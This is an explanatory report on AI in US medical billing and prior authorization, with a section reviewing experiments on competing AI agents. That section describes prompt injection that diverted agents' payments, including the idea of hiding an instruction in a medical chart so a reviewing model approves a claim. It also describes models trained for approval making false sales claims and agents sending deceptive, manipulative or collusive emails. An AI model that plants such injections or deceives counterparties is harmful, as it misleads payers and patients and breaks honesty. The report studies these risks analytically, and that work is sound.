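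At Nebraska Medicine, AI cut the staff time for each appeal letter by 33 to 47 percent, which gives a rough idea of a realistic saving. At that rate, total staff time would rise only if the number of letters grew by more than 50 to 88 percent. Medicare Advantage appeals grew by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024. These figures come from different settings, but they suggest that a large saving per letter could reduce total staff time even as appeals increase.

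The provider's cost of $20 to $30 per request looks about right. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* cites an American Medical Association survey in which physicians and their staff spend 12 hours a week on about 43 requests per physician. That is 17 minutes per request, so the cost estimate implies $72 to $107 an hour. This would be high for clerical staff alone but is plausible if doctors do some of the work.

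One side can also save money while the other's costs rise. Suppose a hospital's cost per cycle falls from $25 to $10, while the insurer still reviews by hand at $45. If each request now takes two cycles instead of one, the hospital spends $20 per request instead of $25, a 20 percent saving. But the insurer's cost doubles to $90, and the combined cost rises from $70 to $110. A company's report of its own costs can't show the combined increase. In *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse* (Shryock, 2026), PHTI director Caroline Pearson similarly says that efficiency gains tend to stay within organizations instead of lowering costs across the system.

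### What billing disputes cost before AI

*A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, by Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, has the best estimates of what doctors lose in billing disputes. They used records of insurers' responses to claims for about 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015, which show each denial and resubmission.

The records don't include what a resubmission costs the practice, so Dunn and colleagues inferred it from doctors' choices. In their simplified example, one resubmission in five succeeds, and a practice resubmits a denied $100 claim but not an $80 one. The expected payment from resubmitting is $20 for the first claim and $16 for the second, so the cost of a resubmission must be between those amounts. With a fuller version of this method, they estimated an average cost of $14 for Medicaid, $10 for Medicare and $17 for private insurers.

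| Insurer | Visits with a denied item | Revenue never collected, per visit | Cost of resubmitting, per visit | Total loss, as a share of the visit's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 24% | $9.75 | $2.75 | 17.6% |
| Medicare | 6.7% | $2.66 | $1.27 | 4.7% |
| Private | 4.1% | $1.79 | $0.58 | 2.4% |

These are averages over all visits, including those without a denial. The uncollected revenue is a transfer, because the doctor has already treated the patient and the insurer keeps the money. Only the resubmission cost uses up resources, and it is between a fifth and a third of the doctors' loss. The true waste is larger, since Dunn and colleagues left out the insurers' own costs and the work of preparing the first claim.

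Doctors gave up on about two thirds of denied Medicaid claims. These are the kind of small claims that AI could make worth contesting.

The transfer can also reduce access to care, because doctors can refuse to see Medicaid patients. Dunn and colleagues followed doctors who moved between states. Moving to a state where billing problems consumed about 10 percentage points more of a visit's value made a doctor 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid. A typical difference in fees between states changed acceptance by 0.6 points. Among medical groups with clinics in several states, the effects were 1.5 points for billing problems and 2.2 points for fees. These effects are modest, but they mean that denials can reduce access about as much as low fees do.

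Medicaid could therefore pay less per visit and keep the same doctors if it denied fewer claims. By the paper's estimate, cutting fees by 10 percent and denials by 20 percent would leave doctors' acceptance of Medicaid patients unchanged and save $10 a visit, or about $2 billion a year. The extra denials are worth keeping only if they prevent at least that much fraud or wasteful care. Dunn and colleagues did not measure how much the denials prevent.

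### When review is worth its price

Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured how much review saves on prescription drugs in Medicare. They studied people on low incomes, who pay almost nothing for covered drugs. The government assigns many of these people to a drug plan at random, and plans differ in which drugs need approval. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who wanted the same drug, only some of whom needed approval for it.

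Requiring approval for a drug, known as prior authorization, cut its use by 26.9 percent. Across all restricted drugs from 2007 to 2015, prior authorization saved about $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork.

The $96 comes from a model fitted to data on drug use, while the $10 is calculated from costs in other studies. The paper's preferred assumptions of $22.48 per request, a 4 percent rejection rate and 0.299 restricted drugs per person give about $7. The published $9.76 matches the paper's higher cost of $31.30 per request. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

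The insurer's cost is a bigger uncertainty. Brot and colleagues put it at $3.95 per request, compared with $40 to $50 in the figures PHTI uses. The low figure may leave out much of the clinical review. But even at $60 to $80 per request for both sides, the paperwork would cost only $19 to $25 per person. At the $72 to $96 in the escalation example, it would cost $22 to $30, still less than a third of the savings. So some adversarial effort is worth its price to whoever pays for the drugs, even with moderate escalation.

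It is less clear whether society gains. A patented drug often costs much less to make than to buy, so part of the $96 is a transfer from drug companies to taxpayers. Patients also lose something. About half of those who didn't get the restricted drug took a related one, but the other half took nothing in its class.

Brot and colleagues used people's responses to drug prices to estimate how much patients valued the drugs they missed. If prior authorization deters the patients who value the drug least, the loss is about $56 per person per year, less than the net saving of $86. If it deters patients at random, the loss is $207, more than twice the saving. The estimated effects on health were too imprecise to settle the matter.

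The savings also depend on which drugs insurers restrict. If insurers required approval for every drug, the extra paperwork would cost more than it saved, because many requests would be for drugs that patients were going to get anyway. By making review cheaper, AI gives insurers a reason to restrict more services, including ones where few requests are inappropriate.

Prior authorization could also become less effective if AI fills in the forms. It works partly by collecting information about the patient and partly by being a nuisance, so that doctors request a drug only when they think it is worth the trouble. Participants in PHTI's workshop worried that AI-written justifications would raise approval rates and medical spending. But Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy suggesting that most of the benefit comes from monitoring rather than hassle. If that holds for drugs, AI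 could make requests easier while most of the savings remained.

Review also seems worthwhile for nonemergency ambulance rides, which are vulnerable to improper billing. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* found that prior authorization reduced the total cost of care, with no sign of more hospital stays. But scheduled dialysis fell by 1 percent and unscheduled dialysis rose by about 19 percent, so some patients may have missed a ride they needed.

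Delays can be more dangerous in other kinds of care. *Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* cites a survey of 730 cancer doctors in which nearly a third said prior authorization had led to a serious event such as a hospital stay or permanent disability, and 7 percent said it had contributed to a patient's death. Doctors dislike prior authorization and may be too quick to blame it, but any estimate that counted only paperwork would leave out these harms.

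Administrative spending alone is weak evidence of waste. Zarek Brot says in the University of Chicago Harris School's *New Study Finds Medicare's Prior Authorization Bureaucracy Produces Program Savings* (2023) that "bureaucracy may be there for a reason".

### Has AI made administration cheaper?

CAQH (2025), an industry group that surveys insurers and providers, estimates in its latest index that the national number of medical administrative transactions grew 10 percent, from 62.3 to 68.8 billion, while spending on them fell 9 percent, from $83.0 to $75.3 billion. The average cost per transaction fell by about 18 percent, from $1.33 to $1.09.

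That is the reverse of the escalation example, but it is weak evidence about AI. CAQH credits more electronic transactions and a lower cost for each one, and much of that is ordinary data exchange. The total also includes routine steps such as checking that a patient is insured, so a sharp rise in disputes might not show in it. The category closest to the disputes is attachments, the records that providers send to support a claim or request. The fully electronic share of attachments fell from 32 to 24 percent after a cyberattack in February 2024 forced many organizations back to manual work.

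AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of medical insurers and 25 percent of providers used AI in 2025. The national totals don't separate organizations that use AI from those that don't, so they can't show its effect on spending.

PHTI found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the software is paid for. It also concluded that AI has not reduced costs across the system, but based this mainly on what workshop participants reported. Neither finding shows that AI has increased costs.

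The calculation should also include AI's benefits, but estimates of them vary widely. PHTI says AI scribes save about two hours per physician per year. Deepti Pandita, a physician executive at the University of California, Irvine, told Medical Economics that AI-assisted documentation saves 12 to 20 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that comes to 44 to 73 hours, at least 20 times PHTI's estimate. If a doctor's time is worth $100 an hour, a scribe would save about $200 a year by PHTI's estimate and more than $4,000 by Pandita's, so the choice of estimate could decide whether a scribe is worth its cost.

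Scribes also have benefits besides saving time. Shryock reports that at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 52.6 to 30.7 percent in the 84 days after scribes were introduced. A before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the effect, but a drop that large would be valuable even if scribes caused only part of it.

A net deadweight loss from AI is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most plausible for tools meant mainly to win disputes, such as software that writes appeals or responds to them. AI scribes are more likely to be worth their cost because they also do work that doctors would otherwise do themselves.

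### Who pays

Patients pay part of any increase directly. If a visit is billed one level higher and costs $40 more, a patient who owes 20 percent of the bill pays an extra $8. A patient who hasn't met the deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance contributes, could owe the full $40. Patients also lose time. Altman (2026), in *Are the Tradeoffs from Prior Authorization Worth It?*, reports that four in ten people with chronic conditions call prior authorization their biggest burden in getting care.

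Insurers eventually pass their share of the cost on through premiums. Employers and workers pay it in private insurance, as Dai and colleagues point out, while taxpayers fund the higher payments to Medicare Advantage plans until the government adjusts its formula. Most of this is a transfer, but it creates a deadweight loss when higher premiums lead people to drop coverage that was worth more to them than it cost to provide. Nobody has measured how many people have done so because of AI. The number is probably small so far, because the Blue Cross estimate amounts to less than $5 per member per year.

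Providers who adopt AI late could lose the most. Suppose an insurer pays ten clinics $1 million each. Eight of them install an AI scribe and bill 5 percent more, which would raise the total from $10 million to $10.4 million. The insurer then cuts all rates by 3.8 percent to bring the total back to $10 million. The two clinics without a scribe now receive about $962,000 each, while the other eight receive about $1.01 million each.

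| | Before | After scribes | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinic with a scribe | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,009,600 |
| Each clinic without one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $961,500 |

A clinic with a scribe gains only $9,600, before paying for the software. A clinic without one loses $38,500, although its own billing never changed. The two remaining clinics now have a strong reason to buy scribes. If they do, and the insurer cuts rates again, each of the ten clinics will be back at $1 million, minus the cost of the scribes.

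PHTI and Dai et al. both warn of this outcome, but neither has measured it. PHTI cites federal data showing that providers without AI are more often small, rural or independent. Those data come from a survey of hospitals' use of predictive AI, so they are only indirect evidence about scribes in small practices. The harm also depends on how insurers respond. Downcoding aimed at high-level visits, like Cigna's, should have little effect on a clinic that bills low codes, but a cut to everyone's rates would reduce its payments too.

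Small practices were at a disadvantage before AI. Dunn and colleagues estimate that practices with one or two doctors lost 3.1 percent of a privately insured visit's value to billing problems, compared with 2.3 percent at larger practices. For Medicare visits, the losses were 5.9 and 4.4 percent. Free scribes like Doximity's could help small practices document as thoroughly as a large hospital system, but the practices would still need someone to handle denials.

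## What do AI agents do when set against each other in experiments?

In experiments where AI agents bargain for opposing parties, the side with the weaker agent usually gets a worse deal and may not notice. There is less evidence that competition makes agents deceptive, and even less that better models make the whole system work worse. A small medical practice could soon use a cheap AI agent to handle its denied claims while a national insurer uses a better one, but none of these experiments involved medical bills.

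All the agents run on large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones tested, so the size of each effect is less reliable than its direction.

### Does the stronger agent win?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices for real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost and only the buyer was given its budget. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

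Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its principal by pairing a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
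| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Buyers with a weak agent paid roughly 2 percent more, while sellers with a weak agent collected about 9.5 percent less. These percentages refer to the price, so the sellers' profit fell by a much larger percentage, although the paper describes the 9.5 percent as lower profit. Suppose a product costs the seller $80 and two strong agents settle on $94. If a weak agent lets the price fall by 9.5 percent, the seller gets $85, and its profit drops from $14 to $5.

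The choice of agent also mattered more for sellers in the wider tournament. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that the seller had private information about its costs that a good agent could exploit. A hospital similarly knows more about the patient than the insurer does, so it might gain more from a better agent.

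Some losses had little to do with bargaining skill. The buyer agent running on Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases. Other buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Weaker buyers with low budgets tended to keep haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds. This haggling resembles the "bot wars" over prior authorization, but it occurred mostly with weaker models, so better ones may waste fewer messages.

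In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an agent to trade their belongings for them. Nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees then carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

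For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku.

The employees mostly couldn't tell the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

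Anthropic sells both models and benefits from evidence that the expensive one is worth buying, but it assigned them at random, so the price differences are hard to dismiss. The company says it did not make the market especially adversarial. Coworkers trading ping-pong balls have less reason to fight than a hospital and an insurer, so the differences could be larger in a billing dispute.

An insurer that handles millions of claims could easily detect a small difference between two agents by trying both. A two-doctor clinic with a few dozen denials a year could not, and a patient with one denial has nothing to compare it with. The weaker side might therefore keep using a poor agent for years.

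These losses are transfers from one side to the other. Both experiments measured how the agents divided the money, but not whether two strong agents spend more on the argument than two weak ones.

### Winning without a better case

Some tactics work even when the agents are equally capable. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any difference in results came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

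Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more when they reached a deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents still earned more overall because they were less likely to end without a deal.

That advantage may not carry over to billing. A landlord and tenant who can't agree both lose a deal they wanted, but when a hospital and an insurer can't agree on a denied claim, the insurer keeps the money. So the hospital has to persuade the insurer to pay, and keeping it talking by being pleasant won't be enough.

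In Project Deal, asking for an aggressive agent made no clear difference to sales or prices. This is compatible with the competition's result, because contestants revised their instructions over several rounds to win prizes, while the employees in Project Deal stated a preference in a short interview. The competition was also large enough to detect effects that would not show up in a market with 186 deals.

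Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents partly on how few turns they needed and what impression they left on the other side. A hospital that judges its appeal software only by money recovered gives the vendor no reason to care about either.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. Some businesses used familiar tricks, such as advertising fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting text that the customer's agent might mistake for an instruction to choose them. The researchers found that prompt injection could be effective.

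Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. An insurer's model also reads text from the other side, so a provider could in principle hide an instruction in a 400-page medical chart telling the model to approve the claim. A strong model might ignore it, but an insurer that chose its model for its low price would be more exposed.

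Longer records might confuse a reviewing model even without a hidden instruction. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit, the value of what they received minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents chose worse options even though they had more good ones available. If irrelevant pages distract a claims reviewer in the same way, padding a note could help a claim even when it adds no evidence, but nobody has tested this with medical records.

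The customers' agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepting the third. According to the paper, being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In such a market, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. The bias matters less in billing, since an insurer doesn't choose among several hospitals' bids for the same claim.

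### Does competition make agents deceive?

The best-known evidence comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers commented and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning pitch. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. Another model checked the pitches for claims that the product description did not support.

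In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the description never mentioned the material and the model had instructions to be truthful. The training made the pitches more persuasive, including to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but its tables show that these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, while the one that raised deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent raised sales by 5.9 points.

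The 14.0 percent is also a relative increase on a small base. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches among 1,024 products. The checking model reviewed the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54 percent as misleading both before and after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies. The table gives the first audience's rates for the method that uses customers' comments. The last two columns give the relative changes, averaged over both models and both methods.

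| What the checking model looked for | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Average change, first audience | Average change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +25.4% | 0.0% |
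| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased with both audiences, but populism isn't necessarily deceptive. Disinformation in campaigns did not increase on average with the second audience. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen with the first audience but fell for Llama. The results therefore support a modest increase in false sales claims more strongly than a general increase in deception.

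It is also unclear whether competition caused the increase. During training, each model's drafts competed only with its own other drafts, so a monopolist could have trained the model the same way to write advertisements that please customers. The experiment shows that optimizing for approval can produce false claims. A scribe that a vendor tuned for revenue could likewise drift toward inflated codes even if no insurer challenged them.

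Two other studies suggest that an agent's stated goal affects its behavior, with or without a rival. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten models in a simulated market for online content. Presenting the task as a matter of economic survival increased how often they chose harmful content by an average of 14.8 percentage points. They made those choices from the start rather than learning them, and agents that behaved ethically earned more. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested profit-oriented instructions in 3,600 trials set in fictional companies, and warns that people could deliberately use such instructions to make models more permissive.

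In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between AI agents running vending-machine businesses in 20 simulated markets, each lasting a year. The study included thirteen models, and typically four agents competed for the same customers. They were told to make a profit but were given no instructions about honesty. They could set prices, order stock and email each other.

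A model that classified the emails flagged 12.6 percent for false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. Two other models flagged 11.5 and 10.4 percent. About 65 percent of the flagged emails contained false factual claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion, which the next section covers.

The agents tended to respond in kind. If a rival had recently sent an agent a flagged email, the odds that the agent's next email to that rival was also flagged were 1.65 times as high. An agent that would otherwise send flagged emails 12 percent of the time would do so about 18 percent of the time. Part of this could be because some agents send more flagged emails in general, but the odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behavior.

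Bad emails drew bad replies, which looks like the first step of an escalation, but the emails got better over time. The odds of an email being flagged fell by about 10 percent per simulated month, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their original level by the end of the year.

Many of the false statements may have been mistakes. The classifier could check the reasoning summaries for 131 emails containing false claims, and it confirmed intent to deceive in none of them. In 137 cases the agents made false claims about payments that they could have looked up, and in most of those they had read the ledger within the past simulated day. The summaries omit some of a model's reasoning, so some deception could have gone undetected. An insurer that paid a claim for an invented transfusion would lose the same amount whether the software lied or made a mistake.

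All the emails came from competitive markets, so the study can't show how often agents would make false claims without a rival. Twelve of the models made an average profit of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they had competitors. The difference doesn't measure waste, since the competitors had to share customers and may also have lowered their prices.

More capable models were no more likely to send flagged emails and didn't single out weaker rivals. A more capable agent may still get a better deal, but these results don't suggest it would do so by lying more.

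### Can better models make the whole system worse?

In the contest model, better tools on both sides can leave everyone worse off because the two efforts cancel. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which better models are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. The part of an agent's trade that responds to the $20 gap is corrective, because it moves the price toward the true value. The rest is non-corrective, and may be a reaction to a news story, a recent price trend or a shortage of cash. Different agents' non-corrective trades tend to cancel out if they are independent, but add up if the agents react alike.

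Let σ² be the variance of one agent's non-corrective trades, N the number of agents, and ρ the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average trade is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If σ is $100 and there are 100 agents, the average has a standard deviation of $10 when ρ is zero and $71 when ρ is 0.5. With a million agents, it would still be about $71 when ρ is 0.5.

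Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Non-corrective trades were more strongly correlated between more capable pairs of models. Adding more agents could not reduce the variance for the whole group below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, so buying from several vendors might not prevent correlated trading.

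That evidence is thin because all 21 pairs came from only seven models. "Non-corrective" also doesn't always mean wrong. The scenarios varied in analysts' opinions and price trends as well as in the gap, so two models that sensibly considered the same analyst's view would also count as correlated.

The second part of the study simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders ran on the same AI model, and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, replacing random traders with AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it traded more cautiously, not because its traders shared a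 mistake.

The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary in each round, saying that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the traders to use the lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders. Sonnet now traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

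This shows that shared false information can make AI traders worse than useless. It is weaker evidence about capability, because every AI trader in a given market used the same model and received the same bad advice, and strong and weak models could both fail that way. A better test would mix models in one market and compare groups of strong models with groups of weak ones, keeping the overlap in traders' information the same in each group.

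In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a model's capability did not reliably predict how the market turned out. Firms' agents sometimes undercut each other until the market collapsed, and larger models were no better at avoiding this. A relatively small model trained to keep markets stable did better than all the leading models tested, and its presence also helped competitors without that training. But it had trained against opponents that did not adapt, so an insurer that learned to exploit a hospital's restraint would be a harder test.

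Ross and colleagues also apply their framework to medical billing in an appendix. The general level of billing replaces the share price, and the level that accurate coding would produce replaces the true value. Hospitals' agents push billing up and insurers' agents push it down. If many hospitals' models share a mistake, such as treating one slightly low blood value as anemia, adding more hospitals won't average it out. Insurers' models that learn from the resulting claims may then deny more claims, and hospitals' models may adapt to the denials.

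This account describes what could happen and does not report a test in health care. The paper leaves open whether its findings extend beyond simulated financial markets.

The framework fits billing imperfectly because its non-corrective actions average out to zero over time, while upcoding consistently raises bills. It can also miss damage when the two sides' actions cancel. If a hospital adds $50 to a $1,000 bill and the insurer cuts $50, the payment is correct and there is no error under the framework. But both sides have still paid for the software and the dispute, and an honest hospital that faces the same cut is underpaid. The contest model describes that waste better. Correlated mistakes are more useful for explaining why coding might shift at many unrelated hospitals at once.

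### A billing agent against a review agent

Apart from the hospital simulation Medi-Sim, which comes up later under audits and human review, no published experiment seems to have set an AI agent that bills for care against one that reviews the claims, though several include parts of such a setup.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) has two agents play the parties in a legal dispute and a third play the mediator, with up to five rounds of bargaining. In *DRAssist* (2025), models act as a neutral judge rather than as the parties, resolving car-insurance disputes after reading both sides' arguments. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) is the closest in subject, but its model has no opponent. The model checks medical bills against the rules in force on the date of care. It can find a bill supported,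 unsupported or insufficiently documented, or report that it can't evaluate the bill reliably.

A full experiment could start with 500 anonymized hospital stays. Independent doctors and coders would decide the correct codes for each stay in advance and mark the cases where reasonable experts disagree. The billing agent would see the whole chart and try to collect as much as possible. The review agent would see the claim, ask for records and try to pay as little as possible. They could exchange requests and appeals until one gave up or they reached a limit. After every 50 stays, agents allowed to adapt would see their results and could revise their strategies.

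The important comparison is between agents facing a fixed opponent and agents facing one that adapts. The table gives invented results for the total pages the two agents write per claim.

| Billing agent | Review agent | Pages per claim, without escalation | Pages per claim, with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 10 | 10 |
| Adapts | Fixed | 14 | 14 |
| Fixed | Adapts | 13 | 13 |
| Adapts | Adapts | 17 | 40 |

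Adapting by the billing agent adds four pages, and adapting by the review agent adds three. If each agent were just getting better at its own job, the total with both adapting should be about 17 pages. A total of 40 would mean that each side's effort was driving up the other's, which the evidence on real hospitals and insurers has not shown.

Because more pages alone would not prove waste, the researchers would also compare the final payments with the experts' codes. Going from 10 pages to 40 might be worthwhile if it made payments much more accurate, but the extra 30 pages would be wasted if accuracy did not improve.

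Half of the agents should be told to get the payment right, and the other half to maximize their principal's money. If the agents told to maximize money invent diagnoses even against a fixed reviewer, the goal is the cause. Competition is the more likely cause if they do so mainly against a reviewer that adapts. *Moloch's Bargain* could not separate the effect of the goal from the effect of competition.

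Each side could also use either a strong or a weak model, which gives four pairings and would show how much a clinic loses by using a weak model against a strong one. Using models from several companies would show whether they make the same coding mistakes. With four combinations of fixed and adapting agents, two kinds of instruction and four pairings, the 500 stays would produce 16,000 disputes, far fewer than the 120,000 negotiations in the MIT-led competition. People also escalate, so human coders and reviewers should handle a sample of the same stays to measure how much AI adds.

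## Could the agents collude instead of fighting?

When a hospital and an insurer divide a fixed sum, they can both gain only by saving what they would spend fighting over it. In the earlier $1,000 example, each side spent $250 on the dispute, so settling would save them $500 in total and cost nobody else anything. Together they could gain more than that only if a third party paid.

Suppose a hospital bills an insurer $100 too much. If the insurer has to absorb the $100, it will object. But if the higher bill lets it raise premiums by $110, it comes out $10 ahead by letting the bill pass. The hospital gains $100, and employers and workers lose $110.

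| Arrangement | Does the provider gain from a higher code? | Does the insurer gain? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer buys insurance; premium already fixed | Yes | No | The insurer |
| Employer buys insurance; premium can rise | Yes | Possibly | Employers and workers |
| Employer pays workers' medical bills itself | Yes | Usually not, but it may lose little | Employers and workers |
| Medicare Advantage, extra diagnosis | Only if its contract shares the money | Yes | Taxpayers and people on Medicare |

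Collusion differs from shared incentives. In tacit collusion, each side passes up a profit now because it expects the other to retaliate later if it doesn't. If a hospital and an insurer each gain from a higher bill whatever the other does, they have nothing to coordinate. The distinction matters for AI because shared incentives can exist without any software, while agents that colluded would have learned to do so.

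### The diagnosis both sides want

In Medicare Advantage, the third party is the government, which pays the insurer more for members with more recorded illness. In its annual report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. At 2022 rates, his insurer received $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for the diabetes, or $8,010 a year. If his record also listed vascular disease, the insurer received another $3,620, an increase of 45 percent.

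Insurers look for such diagnoses by asking members to complete health assessments and by searching medical records for conditions that doctors didn't report. They sometimes use AI for the searches, according to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), which found that diagnoses added this way raised payments for one in six members.

Some insurers pay a medical group a share of the money they receive from Medicare. If the share is 85 percent, the vascular disease diagnosis brings the group $3,077 and the insurer $543. Both then profit from having the diagnosis on the record, so neither has a financial reason to question it.

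Scribes could add to these diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a report by Abridge that Riverside Health in Virginia, using Abridge's scribe, recorded 14 percent more diagnoses per visit that count toward risk adjustment. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology, where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Abridge sells the scribe used at Riverside, and neither figure shows how many of the added diagnoses were correct.

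The two sides can cooperate on diagnoses and still fight over payment. An insurer would like to keep the $3,620 diagnosis from a visit but cut the visit from level 4 to level 3. Medicare Advantage insurers also denied a larger share of prior authorization requests in 2024 than in 2023, which doesn't look like general cooperation.

#### Why accurate diagnoses can still cost too much

Medicare sets the price of each diagnosis using data from traditional Medicare, where most doctors earn nothing extra for listing every condition. A private plan that lists them all is overpaid, even if every entry is true.

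Suppose that, out of 100 people, 80 cost $8,000 a year each and 20 cost $11,000 because they have a condition that adds $3,000. Their care costs $860,000 in total. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the condition in only 10 of the 20. Those 10 cost $11,000 each, and the other 90 cost $8,333 on average because they include the 10 unrecorded cases. The formula therefore pays $8,333 for everyone and an extra $2,667 for each recorded case.

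A private plan with the same 100 people finds all 20 cases. It collects 100 × $8,333 + 20 × $2,667, or about $886,700. That is 3 percent more than the care costs, and auditors would find nothing wrong in its records.

#### How much it costs

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion (14 percent) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only $22 billion of this, or roughly $600 per member. Most of the rest comes from favorable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their diagnoses predict.

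The coding estimate starts from risk scores, the numbers Medicare uses to adjust payments for illness. Scores for people in private plans are about 10 percent higher than those for similar people in traditional Medicare. The government already cuts the private plans' scores by 5.9 percent to allow for this, which leaves them about 4 percent too high.

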